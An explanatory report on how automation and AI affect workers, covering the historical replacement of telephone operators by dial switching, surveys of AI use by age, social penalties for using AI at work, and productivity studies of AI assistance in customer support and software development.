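In 1920, a telephone call in most American cities went through an operator, who plugged a wire into a switchboard to connect the two lines. About 4% of young, white, American-born working women did this job. Turnover reached 40% a year, so a much larger share worked as operators at some point. AT&T, which ran most of the network and was the largest employer in the United States, began replacing local operators with mechanical switches that callers controlled by turning a dial.

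*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compares cities using differences in when they switched to dial telephone service. The dates come from AT&T's archives and thousands of local newspaper articles. The main comparison covers 2,845 cities of up to 100,000 people, of which 261 had switched by 1940. In cities of this size, the whole network usually switched at once.

The timing was partly chance. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, while Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, kept its operators until 1939. Larger cities generally switched earlier because manual exchanges became harder to run as the number of subscribers grew. Feigenbaum and Gross therefore allowed for different trends in cities of different sizes. They also checked that young women's employment had not been rising unusually fast in cities about to switch.

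#### Women who were already operators

To learn what happened to individual operators, Feigenbaum and Gross had to follow women whose surnames usually changed when they married. They used family trees that genealogists had built on the website FamilySearch, which link the same woman's entries in different censuses. They traced about 27,000 operators for ten years this way and compared them with working neighbours of similar age, family circumstances and background.

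Ten years later, operators whose city had switched were about 8 percentage points less likely to be telephone operators than those whose city had not. The results varied with the women's age before the switch:

| Age before the switch | Still a telephone operator | Still working | In a lower-paid occupation, if working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–20 | −5 points | −3 to −4 points | +6 to +7 points |
| 21–25 | −7 to −8 points | −3 points (not significant) | +13 to +19 points |
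| 26 and over | −12 to −14 points | −7 to −8 points | +6 to +9 points |

The ranges come from two versions of the comparison. In the oldest group, the fall in employment was more than half the size of the fall in operator jobs. Younger women were more likely to find other work, but those in their early twenties often moved to lower-paying occupations. Few women of any age found other jobs in the telephone industry or at private switchboards in hotels and offices.

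"Older" here means over 25, which most studies of AI would count as early or mid-career. The census recorded a woman's age but not her years at the switchboard. Women who were still operators after 25 were more likely to be making a career of it, so their larger losses may reflect how much they had invested in the occupation, an effect of career stage rather than age itself.

#### Young women who came later

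The number of young operators fell by 50% to 80% as soon as a city automated its telephone exchanges. Yet Feigenbaum and Gross found no fall in the employment rate of young women who reached working age afterwards. The estimated change was close to zero, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.8 percentage points either way. The lost operator jobs had employed about 0.7% of young women in the group, so the estimate can't quite rule out a loss of that size. Checks on other samples of cities also found no effect.

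The later cohorts mostly found work in restaurants and offices. Among young women with jobs, the share working as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share working in restaurants rose by 0.8 points and the share working as typists and secretaries rose by 0.5 points. Women aged 21 to 25 moved largely into office jobs that paid about as much as telephone work. Teenagers were more likely to become waitresses, and the typical pay of the occupations they entered fell by about 2%.

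Employers seem to have found new uses for these workers. In a working-paper version, Feigenbaum and Gross found that help-wanted advertisements for typists and waitresses rose by roughly 20% after a switch to automatic exchanges. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs was in industries that had not employed such workers before. If the young women had accepted lower pay to compete for existing jobs, wages should have fallen. They detected no fall, although their wage data can't rule out a change of up to 10%.

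Employment did not recover everywhere. In the cities hit hardest by the Great Depression, young women's employment fell after the switch. Displacement also outweighed new jobs in cities that relied heavily on manufacturing, which mainly employed men. New cohorts adapted well where other employers were hiring people like them.

### What carries over to AI

Computers took much longer to learn than chatbots do. An office worker in 1985 might have needed to learn typing, a set of commands and several programs, so the age gap in basic AI use should be smaller than the gap in computer use was, and should close sooner. Adapting may be harder for people whose whole job changes, such as a translator who now has to correct machine output all day. If AI pushes out older workers as computers did, those who leave should mostly be close to retirement, and few of them will appear in unemployment figures.

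The speed of change makes the computer record less reassuring. The age gap in computer use took about 25 years to disappear after its peak. If a new way of working with AI becomes standard within five years, younger cohorts will not have aged enough to close much of the gap, and older workers will have to learn it or leave.

Replacing a job can take much longer than learning a tool. In a separate study of AT&T, Feigenbaum and Gross found that the company took nearly a century to automate its operators' work because that work was connected to almost every other part of the business. Mechanical switching was also initially profitable only in larger markets. AI systems that work through a company's existing software may require less reorganization, but firms still have to decide who checks the output and who is responsible for mistakes.

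Each switch to dial service took two or three years to prepare, and local newspapers reported it. A girl still at school could see that the operator's job was disappearing and learn to type instead. Students choosing a course today have less information to plan with, because nobody announces when AI will take over a junior analyst's work.

Feigenbaum and Gross argue that the telephone case was in some ways harsher than AI is likely to be, because mechanical switching replaced workers outright, whereas AI also helps people do their jobs. They think few single uses of AI would affect as large a group as telephone operators, or eliminate a job so abruptly. But AI can do part of the work in many entry-level office jobs at once, whereas dialling affected only one occupation and left typing and waiting tables open to the women who would have become operators. Their study compares cities that had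 switched to dialling with cities that had not, so it can't show what would have happened if young women everywhere had lost several of their main occupations in the same decade.

Dialling did resemble AI in one way, since it took over the simplest calls first. Operators still handled long-distance calls and emergencies, which required more experience. White, American-born women aged 16 to 25 made up 69% of operators in the telephone industry in 1920 and 28% in 1940. The workforce grew older as beginners stopped entering the occupation.

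This did little damage to the later cohorts' skills, because a typist or waitress did not need to have worked at a switchboard first. In law and accounting, junior work is also the training. Young people whose work AI takes over may still find other jobs, as the would-be operators did, but these professions may run short of experienced people 15 years later.

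## Surveys of who uses AI at work and who avoids it

Survey results differ on how much AI use at work falls with age. One survey found a gap of 30 percentage points between the youngest and oldest generations, and another found almost none. Much of the difference seems to come from which workers the researchers surveyed and whether employers supplied the tools.

### The main surveys

In February 2026, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults. Gottfried and colleagues report that about four in ten employed people under 50 used chatbots for tasks at work, while older workers used them much less. In June, the talent services firm Seramount surveyed more than 1,800 American white-collar workers at companies with at least 500 staff. Lin (2026) reports in *Only 18% of Gen Z workers want to build AI skills* that Gen Z used AI least and Generation X most. AI use fell most steeply with age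 in the 2025 survey that Jolles and Lordan ran at the London School of Economics (LSE), sponsored by the consulting firm Protiviti.

Two larger studies cover other countries. Suh and Oh (2026), economists at the Bank of Korea, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers online for *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) uses the European Working Conditions Survey, a set of in-person interviews with about 36,600 workers.

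| Survey | Sample | Date | Question | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew (Gottfried and colleagues) | Employed people among 5,119 US adults | February 2026 | Ever use chatbots for tasks at work | 18–29: 41%; 30–49: 43%; 50–64: 29%; 65 and over: 18% |
| Seramount (Lin) | Over 1,800 US white-collar staff of large companies | June 2026 | Use AI in current role | Gen Z: 58%; millennials: 63%; Gen X: 67%; boomers: 60% |
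| LSE and Protiviti (Jolles and Lordan) | 2,794 professional employees in 30 countries, 67% of them managers | Early 2025 | Use AI, including generative AI, in job role | Gen Z: 82%; millennials: 73%; Gen X: 60%; boomers: 52% |
| Bank of Korea (Suh and Oh) | 5,512 Korean workers aged 15–64 | May–June 2025 | Used generative AI for work in the past week | 37% overall, falling with age |
| European Working Conditions Survey (Henseke) | About 36,600 workers in 35 countries | 2024 | Use AI that "simplifies complex mental tasks or makes recommendations" | 12% overall |

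Henseke cites three studies of workers that all found lower AI use among older people, though Henseke's own study controlled for age rather than examining it. Bick and colleagues covered the United States and Europe, Arntz and colleagues covered Germany, and Humlum and Vestergaard covered 11 Danish occupations with high AI exposure. Bick and colleagues also found that the share of American workers using generative AI at work rose from 26% in late 2024 to 43% in early 2026.

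### Why the results differ

The 82% figure from Jolles and Lordan's survey probably describes young managers and technical staff better than young workers in general. Almost half of the Gen Z employees surveyed (47%) helped to build, sell, teach or promote AI as part of their job, compared with about 30% of the two oldest generations. Managers also seem to have made up 50% to 60% of the Gen Z group, although everyone in it was under 29. That share is inferred from the survey's rates of recent AI training, which were 55% for Gen Z managers, 33% for Gen Z non-managers and 45% for Gen Z overall. The survey also included few baby boomers, who made up 6% of the whole sample, or about 170 people.

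Occupation doesn't explain why Pew's and Seramount's results differ. Many Americans under 30 work in shops and restaurants, where a chatbot is of little use. A survey limited to office staff excludes them, which should raise reported AI use most in the youngest group. But Gen Z had the lowest use in Seramount's survey.

A better explanation is that employers provide the tools. Large companies can install an AI assistant on everyone's computer, so older workers don't have to look for one. Pew's figures for individual products fit this explanation. Most ChatGPT users choose it for themselves, and its use falls steeply with age, from 61% of adults under 30 to 37% of those aged 50 to 64. Use of Copilot, which Microsoft builds into its office software, barely varies with age below retirement, at 17% of adults under 30 and 19% of those aged 50 to 64. These figures cover all adults and include private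 use, so they are only indirect evidence about workplaces.

Harvard Business Review's *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (2025) describes a technology company that introduced an AI coding assistant for its 28,698 software engineers. A year later, only 41% of all the engineers had tried it, compared with 39% of those aged 40 and over, so age made little difference. The gap between the older and younger groups was at most four points, unless more than half of the engineers were 40 or over.

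Rank probably matters too. Managers use AI more than entry-level staff, and at a large company many more Gen X than Gen Z employees are managers. Young workers may also under-report their use. If their true rate were 67%, about one in seven Gen Z users would have had to deny using AI to produce the 58% that Seramount found. That seems high for a survey that an outside panel conducted and employers did not see, but under-reporting could explain part of the difference.

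Chance could also explain some of the difference between generations. If Seramount's sample had the same age mix as the American workforce, it would include about 320 Gen Z workers. The 9-point difference between Gen Z and Gen X would then have a margin of error of about 7 points either way, and the 2-point difference between Gen Z and boomers would be too small to distinguish from chance. The survey is good evidence that AI use does not fall steeply with age among office staff at large companies, but much weaker evidence that the youngest workers use it least.

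Wording has a large effect on the overall rate. Henseke's 12% is for 2024, while a telephone survey of workers in the European Union in 2024 and 2025 found that 30% had used "AI-powered tools" in the past year. Part of that difference is growth, but the broader phrase also covers software that people would not think of as a chatbot. In the United States, slides published by the National Academies put the share of workers using AI at least monthly at 47% in 2025, up from 34% the year before. Groundwork Collaborative's *New Groundwork Polling Shows Workers Not Sold on AI in the Workplace* found only three in ten using it weekly.

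Counting only daily users instead of all users does not greatly change the age comparison. In Pew's data, 47% of chatbot users under 30 use one daily, as do 56% of users aged 30 to 49 and 45% of those aged 50 to 64. The share falls to 30% among users over 65. People aged 50 to 64 are less likely than those under 30 to use chatbots at all, but those who do are about as likely to use them daily.

### How much of the gap survives controls

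Suh and Oh compared workers of different ages after adjusting for occupation, industry, education, income, years of experience, firm size and several other characteristics. The table shows how much more likely each age group was to use generative AI than otherwise similar workers in their fifties.

| Age | Difference from workers in their fifties |
|---|---|
| 20–29 | +32 points |
| 30–39 | +23 points |
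| 40–49 | +14 points |
| 60 and over | −2 points (not significant) |

These differences are large, given that 37% of the workforce had used AI for work in the past week. Older Koreans' jobs and schooling therefore can't explain the whole gap. Career stage doesn't seem to explain it either, because among people of the same age, an extra ten years' experience made almost no difference.

The payback theory fits this pattern poorly, because it predicts little age gap in chatbot use until close to retirement. Among Korean workers, use fell steadily with age from the twenties and levelled off at 60. American use drops after 65, but it also falls by 14 points between the 30–49 and 50–64 groups, most of whom have plenty of time left to benefit.

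Suh and Oh think the decline is consistent with the idea that "digital natives" find new interfaces easier to learn. That would be a cohort effect, but their single survey can't rule out an age effect.

In Europe, too, generative AI use varied by occupation. Only 1.5% of workers in the least exposed fifth of occupations used it, compared with nearly a quarter in the most exposed fifth. But Henseke notes that earlier studies consistently found higher use among younger, better-educated and male workers within the same occupation.

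The Korean analysis does not control for whether the employer supplied AI tools. The surveys may differ because age matters a great deal when workers have to find, try out and perhaps pay for the tools themselves, and much less when employers provide them. Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish results, as Henseke describes them, show that encouragement from employers substantially raises use, but not whether it raises older workers' use more. A company that gave an AI assistant to some departments before others could find out by comparing the age gaps in use between the two groups.

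### Is the gap narrowing?

Pew asked about chatbot use for any purpose in both 2024 and 2026.

| Age | Use in 2024 | Use in 2026 | Gap with under-30s in 2024 | Gap with under-30s in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 55% | 66% | n/a | n/a |
| 30–49 | 41% | 61% | 14 points | 5 points |
| 50–64 | 25% | 42% | 30 points | 24 points |
| 65 and over | 12% | 23% | 43 points | 43 points |

People in their thirties and forties have nearly caught up with the youngest adults in AI use. People aged 50 to 64 have narrowed the gap somewhat. Among those over 65, use almost doubled, but the gap in percentage points has not narrowed.

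Chatbot use in the 30–49 group rose by 20 percentage points in two years, and ageing can explain only about 1.4 points of that. About a tenth of the group can have moved up from the younger group in that time, and the younger group's rate of use was 14 points higher. Most of the increase therefore came from people who took up chatbots in mid-career, as many workers did with computers in the 1980s.

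Pew changed its wording between the surveys, which makes the comparison less exact. In 2024, it asked only people who had heard of chatbots whether they had ever used one. In 2026, it asked whether people ever use one. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up would count as a user in the first survey but probably not in the second. If more young people had done that, the new wording would lower their 2026 figure and make the gap look narrower than it is. The figures also don't isolate use at work, which could change differently if employers install AI tools faster than people adopt them at home.

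### Why some young workers hold back

Seramount's survey found that Gen Z employees were the least interested in getting better at using AI, although the payback theory predicts that younger workers would be the most interested. Only 18% of Gen Z employees wanted to improve, compared with 36% of millennials, 46% of Gen X and 43% of boomers.

Some younger workers may feel that they already know enough. In Pew's survey, 31% of adults under 30 were very or extremely confident in their ability to use chatbots, and the share was well below half in every other age group too. An employer's course in writing prompts may have little to offer people who taught themselves at school or university.

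Others doubt that AI helps. Lin reports that 30% of Gen Z employees believed it made them more efficient, compared with roughly half of their older colleagues. The gap was smaller for quality, with 41% of Gen Z and 56% of Gen X thinking AI improved their work. Differences in rank could explain part of these gaps. A manager who asks AI to summarize a long report saves an afternoon, while a junior analyst may have to check every line of the output before anyone senior sees it.

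Young workers also worry more about how AI use makes them look. In Seramount's survey, 22% of Gen Z feared that people might doubt their abilities if they used AI. Only 8% of boomers had the same fear, as did 10% of both generations in between. Only 27% of Gen Z felt comfortable acknowledging that they had used AI for a task, compared with 47% to 53% of the older generations. Fear of seeming less able can't be the main reason for low interest in AI skills, since 82% of Gen Z did not want to develop them and only 22% reported the fear. It may better explain why people don't tell others they use AI.

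Hidden use is common among workers in general. Euronews' *Workers say AI makes them look more skilled than they are* (2026) reports a survey in which 39% of workers had handed in work without saying AI had helped. Three in ten had let others praise them for something AI largely produced. Most workplaces do not require disclosure, so much of this breaks no rule. In the same survey, 35% said they would struggle to do parts of their current job without AI. This may be a sign of dependence, but some of these people may never have been able to do the work unaided, and 43% said AI had helped them take on responsibilities they did not yet feel qualified for.

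Workers also feel pressure to use AI more. *AI at work* (2026), a survey of 3,001 professionals by LSE and Protiviti, found that 48% worried that others would judge them for not using AI enough, while only 20% worried about being judged for using it. In *Navigating AI in the Workplace* (2026), a survey by SHRM, the American association of human resources professionals, entry-level and early-career staff felt the most pressure to adopt AI, and 45% of them reported it. A junior employee may therefore have reason to use AI and to play down how much of the work it did.

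### How people judge colleagues who use AI

Young workers' fears have some basis. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments on how people judge those who use AI at work. *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) describes each experiment.

In the first, 497 people imagined completing a task at work with either generative AI or a conventional dashboard tool. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and colleagues to see them as lazier, less competent, less diligent and easier to replace. They were also less willing to tell anyone how they had done the work.

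In the second study, 1,215 people read short descriptions of employees who had help from AI, help from another source or no help. They rated the AI users as lazier and less competent, diligent and independent than the others. Reif and colleagues varied the employee's age, occupation and gender across 384 descriptions. Reif told Dolan that the team had thought the penalty might differ between an early-career employee of 25 and one over 40, but it was no larger for either.

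The third experiment tested whether these impressions affect decisions. In it, 801 people completed a task and reported how often they used AI. Another 1,718 people acted as hiring managers and chose between candidates who used AI daily and candidates who never did. The managers knew that their pay would depend on the chosen candidate's performance. Those who didn't use AI tended to prefer candidates who didn't either, while frequent users tended to prefer candidates who used it daily.

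In the fourth, 1,006 people judged candidates for either manual tasks, such as writing notes by hand, or digital ones, such as sending personalised emails. Evaluators who did not use AI thought candidates who did were lazier and a worse fit, especially for manual tasks. The penalty disappeared for digital tasks that suited AI, and evaluators rated AI users as slightly better suited to the job.

The last two results suggest that the penalty should shrink as more managers use AI. A young employee whose whole office uses Copilot probably risks less than one whose supervisor has never tried it.

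Other studies have found different effects of age. In a working paper with the same title as the Harvard Business Review article, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) had 1,026 engineers review identical computer code. Engineers who believed the code's author had used AI rated the author's competence 9% lower, and the paper reports a larger penalty for women and older workers. But according to Dataconomy's *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (2025), the researchers randomly varied only AI use and the author's gender. The result for older workers is therefore weaker evidence than the result for women, because the author's age wasn't randomly varied.

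*Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, a study of patients, supports the findings of Reif and colleagues. The 1,030 participants assessed advertisements for fictitious family doctors. They rated doctors who used AI as less warm and less competent, largely regardless of the doctor's characteristics. Younger participants reacted more strongly than older ones. If the same is true in offices, some of the harshest judgements of young AI users could come from colleagues their own age.

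An equal penalty can still do more harm to a beginner. Reif told Lin that early-career employees lack the record of results that senior employees can use to counter doubts about their effort or ability. This is plausible, but the experiments couldn't test it because the evaluators were judging strangers. Their ratings may resemble first impressions in a job interview more than an annual review by someone who has worked with the employee for years.

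Workers who use AI may also get less help from their colleagues. *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers' Helping Behaviour* found that coworkers formed negative views of employees who worked with AI and were less inclined to help them. Losing this help would hurt beginners most, because they learn much of the job by asking colleagues.

### Why older workers use AI less

Older people have heard less about chatbots and are less confident using them. In Pew's survey, 66% of adults under 30 had heard a lot about chatbots, compared with 35% of those aged 50 to 64 and 20% of those over 65. The shares who were very or extremely confident using them were 31%, 12% and 6% in the same three age groups.

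Part of the confidence gap exists because people who don't use chatbots can't report confidence in using them. Among users, about 48% of under-30s, 29% of those aged 50 to 64 and 26% of those over 65 are confident. The gap is still considerable, and low confidence could cause low use or result from it, since practice builds confidence.

Distrust of AI explains little of the age gap in its use, because trust differs far more between users and non-users than between generations. In Jolles and Lordan's survey, 51% of Gen Z users and 49% of boomer users were confident that AI-driven decisions were accurate and reliable, compared with 27% of Gen Z non-users and 19% of boomer non-users.

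Older workers don't appear to feel more threatened, either. In summer 2023, 55% of Gen Z and 56% of millennials told the American Staffing Association that automation could easily replace their job, compared with 41% of Gen X and 26% of baby boomers (ASA, 2023). KPMG's more recent *American workers leading AI revolution* found that six in ten Gen Z workers feared that AI could replace their role within two years. In Pew's survey, too, adults under 30 were the most likely to expect AI to affect them badly. Boomers may worry less because they expect to retire first, or because they think their experience protects them. Fear of replacement could still put off the older workers who feel it, but it can't explain why older workers as a group use AI less.

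Outright refusal is rare. Jolles and Lordan asked non-users which incentive would make them most likely to adopt AI, and 22% of boomers said none would, compared with 9% of Gen Z. That is about 11% of all boomer employees and 2% of all Gen Z employees. Each figure is based on roughly 80 non-users, so the 22% represents fewer than 20 people. Asked what would most motivate them, non-users in every generation most often named a specific problem at work that AI could help solve, which suggests that many older non-users are waiting for a reason to start.

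### Does training close the gap?

Jolles and Lordan argue that differences in training explain much of the gap in AI use between generations. Older employees had received less AI training, and those who had been trained used AI almost as much as their younger colleagues.

| | Gen Z | Baby boomers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI training in the past year | 45% | 25% | 20 points |
| Used AI, among trained employees | 96% | 87% | 9 points |
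| Used AI, among untrained employees | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| Used AI, all employees | 82% | 52% | 30 points |

Boomers were less likely than Gen Z workers to have received training, even at the same rank. Among managers, 32% of boomers and 55% of Gen Z had received some. Among other staff, the figures were 12% and 33%.

Even if training caused the whole difference in AI use between trained and untrained employees, training boomers at the same rate as Gen Z would not close the gap between the two generations. If 45% of boomers had received training, as in Gen Z, their overall use would be 0.45 × 87% + 0.55 × 40%, or about 61%, and the gap would shrink from 30 points to 21. Training everyone would reduce it to 9 points, but only if those not yet trained responded as well as those who already had been.

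Differences between workers with and without AI training probably aren't due to the training alone. People who already use AI have more reason to sign up for a course, and managers may send the staff who show most interest. Jolles and Lordan acknowledge in a footnote that their one-off survey can't establish causation.

Selection alone could produce the same figures. Of every 100 baby boomers, 52 use AI and 25 have had training, and about 22 of those 25 use AI. This could happen if training changed nobody's behaviour and 22 of the 52 users, but only 3 of the 48 non-users, signed up for it. Users would have to be about seven times as likely as non-users to take a course, which is a large difference but a possible one for a voluntary course in a tool they already like. The true effect of training probably lies somewhere between zero and the 47-point difference between trained and untrained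 boomers, and the survey data are not enough to narrow that range.

Henseke's European results also suggest caution, though they cover workplace training of any kind. Workers in more exposed occupations use AI more, especially if they have had recent training. A one standard deviation increase in exposure raised use by 4.0 percentage points more among trained workers than among untrained ones. When Henseke also adjusted for education, job content and workers' influence over decisions, this difference fell to 2.7 points and narrowly missed statistical significance. Part of the apparent effect of training came from differences in the people and jobs that receive it.

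Training may still matter a lot to the people who lack it. In Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish survey, non-users cited a need for training more often than any other barrier. Employers could measure its effect by randomly offering a course to some of the older staff who don't use AI, then comparing everyone who was offered a place with everyone who wasn't. They would need to include those who were offered a place but didn't attend, because leaving them out would bring back the selection problem. They would also need to follow up several months later, since people may try a new tool in the week after a course and then return to their old way of working. Among Jolles and Lordan's non-users, 45% of boomers and 31% of Gen Z chose hands-on workshops designed for their own role, well ahead of online courses with certificates.

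## Productivity studies: who gains from AI assistance

How much workers gain from AI depends on the work and on what they could already do, and studies disagree about who gains most. In customer support, AI made the newest agents far more productive and did little for veterans. In open-source software, senior developers produced more with AI, while beginners showed no clear benefit. These studies compared people by experience or skill rather than by age.

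### Customer support

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) followed 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by online chat for a large American software company. Most worked in the Philippines, and their customers owned small businesses in the United States. A typical chat lasted 40 minutes, most of which the agent spent working out what was wrong.

The company gave some of the agents an AI assistant, mostly between late 2020 and early 2021. It was based on GPT-3, a language model that came out two years before ChatGPT. During a chat, the assistant suggested replies and linked to relevant technical documents. The agent could use a suggestion, edit it or ignore it.

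The assistant passed on the habits of the best agents because its developer trained it on past chats and gave more weight to those by top performers. Each chat was labeled with how long it took and whether the agent solved the problem. Good agents ask more questions before proposing a solution, but they may not be able to explain how they choose those questions. A model trained on their chats can still suggest the next question, so beginners received some of this tacit knowledge as ready-made sentences.

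Trainers could take only a few agents at a time, so members of the same team received the assistant in different months. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond compared changes in output among agents who had just received it with changes among those who had not. Managers decided who went first, which could have biased the comparison if they chose people who were about to improve. But a randomized pilot with about 50 workers gave similar results.

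| Agents | Change in problems solved per hour |
|---|---|
| All | +0.3 (15%) |
| Least skilled fifth | +0.5 (36%) |
| Most skilled fifth | No significant change |
| Less than a month in the job | +0.7 |
| More than a year in the job | No effect |

Skill and time in the job seem to matter separately, because the estimates for each adjust for the other.

New agents also improved faster with AI. They started out solving about 1.8 problems an hour. Without AI, they took eight to ten months to reach 2.5 an hour. Those who had the assistant from the start took two months, and passed 3 an hour after five months. A year's experience may therefore have become less valuable to the employer, although the study has no data on wages.

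The most skilled agents solved a slightly smaller share of problems once they had the assistant, and their customers were slightly less satisfied. The suggestions may have distracted the agents, or led them to accept an adequate reply instead of writing a better one. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, also found signs that AI can disrupt the work of top performers.

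Agents with more than a year in the job were more sceptical at first, following 30% of the AI's suggestions, compared with 37% among those with less than three months. The difference disappeared within five months, even though the more experienced agents had the least to gain.

Technical failures offered a partial test of whether beginners were learning or depending on the tool. When the assistant stopped working, agents who had been using it still finished chats 15% to 25% faster than before they received it. The gain was small after one month of use and larger after three, and agents who had often ignored the suggestions showed no such gain. This points to learning rather than dependence. But failures were rare and lasted a few hours at most, and customers may have had different problems on those days. The test also measured only speed, so it can't show whether agents solved as many problems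 without help.

### Coding assistants at large firms

Early trials with software developers gave a similar result. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues) combined experiments at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and a large unnamed company. Each firm gave a random group of developers an early version of GitHub Copilot, which suggested how to complete the code they were typing. This version predated AI agents that carry out whole tasks.

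Among 4,867 developers, those who used an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks. The standard error was 10 percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 46%. Less experienced developers were more likely to adopt the assistant and gained more from it.

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond list other early experiments in which AI narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger performers, in professional writing, a law exam, programming and consulting. By 2024, the evidence that AI helps novices most looked fairly consistent.

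### Code on GitHub

*Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite in records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise short blocks of AI-written code. To produce examples, they had one language model describe a human-written block in English and another write new code from the description. They applied the classifier to more than 30 million commits (saved sets of changes) by about 160,000 developers between 2019 and 2024.

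In the United States, developers who had just joined GitHub used AI for 37% of their code, compared with 27% among the most experienced. Yet the newcomers showed no statistically significant gain in output. Going from no AI to the American average of 29% was associated with 3.6% more commits per quarter across all developers and 6.2% more among senior developers.

These estimates are small and probably understate the true effects, because the classifier's mistakes blur the difference between heavy and light users. Newcomers may have made a modest gain that the data could not detect. Daniotti and colleagues compared each developer with the same person in other quarters, which controls for lasting differences such as talent but not for changes in what people work on. A developer who started an ambitious project and used AI for it would seem to have produced more because of AI, even if the project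 was the real reason. Commits also measure the amount of activity rather than its value.

Daniotti and colleagues favour the explanation that senior developers are quicker to understand AI-written code and notice mistakes in it. In a qualitative study of software engineers, Feng and Yun (2026) found that experienced developers stayed in control by giving AI detailed instructions, while novices struggled between relying on it too much and cautiously avoiding it. This fits the explanation, but a qualitative study can't show how much the difference affects output.

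### METR's trials of experienced developers

Experienced developers do not always gain either. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects, on which they had worked for five years on average. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or prohibit AI use. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

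Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The trial included no beginners, so it can't show whether they would have done better.

Some of the slowdown may have come from unfamiliarity with the tool. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?* reports that the only participant who had used Cursor for more than 50 hours before the study worked 38% faster with AI. However, one person is very weak evidence.

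METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) reports data from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks:

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 (16 people) | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning developers, from August 2025 (10 people) | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers, from August 2025 (47 people) | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

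METR considers the later estimates unreliable, and they probably understate the benefit. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so those who valued it most were less likely to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants also held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in 2 hours but would otherwise take 20. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have discouraged participation. Participants who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took.

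One participant completed none of the tasks that the trial required them to do without AI. That shows a strong preference, but not dependence.

The benefit also varied with the task and the person. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) estimated that AI shortened tasks by 6% overall, by 12% for tasks on which developers had expected a large saving, and by 25% for the developer who seemed to gain most. All the developers were experienced, so years in the occupation can't explain much of the variation.

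### Why the results differ

AI saves time on a task only if giving instructions and correcting the output take less time than doing the work by hand:

time saved = time by hand − (time to instruct the AI + time to check and repair its output)

Experts check AI's work faster than beginners do, but they also do the work faster without AI. Either group can therefore save more time by using AI, as the invented figures below illustrate.

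| Worker and task | Hours by hand | Hours to instruct the AI | Hours to check and repair | Change in total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner, routine task | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −75% |
| Expert, routine task | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −25% |
| Beginner, complex task | 20 | 2 | 18 | None |
| Expert, complex task in an unfamiliar project | 10 | 1 | 4 | −50% |
| Expert, complex task in their own project | 3 | 1 | 2.6 | +20% |

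Customer support resembles the first two rows. Many questions recur, customers soon reveal whether an answer worked, and the model had already learned from the best agents. Beginners had a lot of room to improve, while the top agents received suggestions based partly on their own past chats. METR's first trial resembles the last row. Its participants knew their projects so well that AI could save them little time. But in the wider literature, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that workers gained more from AI when they knew the project.

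Their review classifies a task as complex if it scores high on at least three of four features: the knowledge it requires, how unclear its goal is, how much it depends on other tasks and how much context it needs. More than 70% of the experiments they reviewed used simple tasks, where novices tend to gain most. Results on complex tasks were mixed. The research may therefore overstate how much AI helps beginners in professional jobs. Some of the gains on simple tasks may also come from people pasting in AI's answer unchanged, which points to automation rather than learning.

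The studies also tested different generations of AI. The clearest gains for novices come from studies of a GPT-3 assistant and early code completion, while the advantage for senior developers appears in data up to the end of 2024. Better models could have changed who benefits, but the tasks and methods also differed, and the effects of these differences can't be separated using these studies.

### Evidence from AI agents

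*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) applied one method to three generations of AI tools. It combined public GitHub records from 2022 to 2026 with Microsoft's internal usage data for more than 100,000 developers. It compared each person who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many people who appeared not to use AI in the same year could have been using it privately.

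| Tools adopted | Increase in commits |
|---|---|
| Code completion | 40% |
| Code completion and agents that work alongside the developer | 140% |
| Both of these and agents that work on their own | 180% |

The percentage gains were larger for developers who had been less active. These developers may include senior engineers who write most of their code in private company projects, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that beginners gained more. Percentage gains also look larger from a low base. Going from 2 commits a week to 6 is a 200% gain, while going from 50 to 90 is an 80% gain even though it adds ten times as many commits.

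Much of the extra code never became a product. All three kinds of tool together raised the number of software releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute this smaller increase to stages that still need people, such as reviewing code before it joins a project, which senior developers often do. If a junior developer uses AI to write three times as much code and a senior colleague has to check it, the junior's measured output rises while the senior takes on extra work. The customer-support study avoids this problem because its agents worked separately, so one agent's mistakes did not slow down another.

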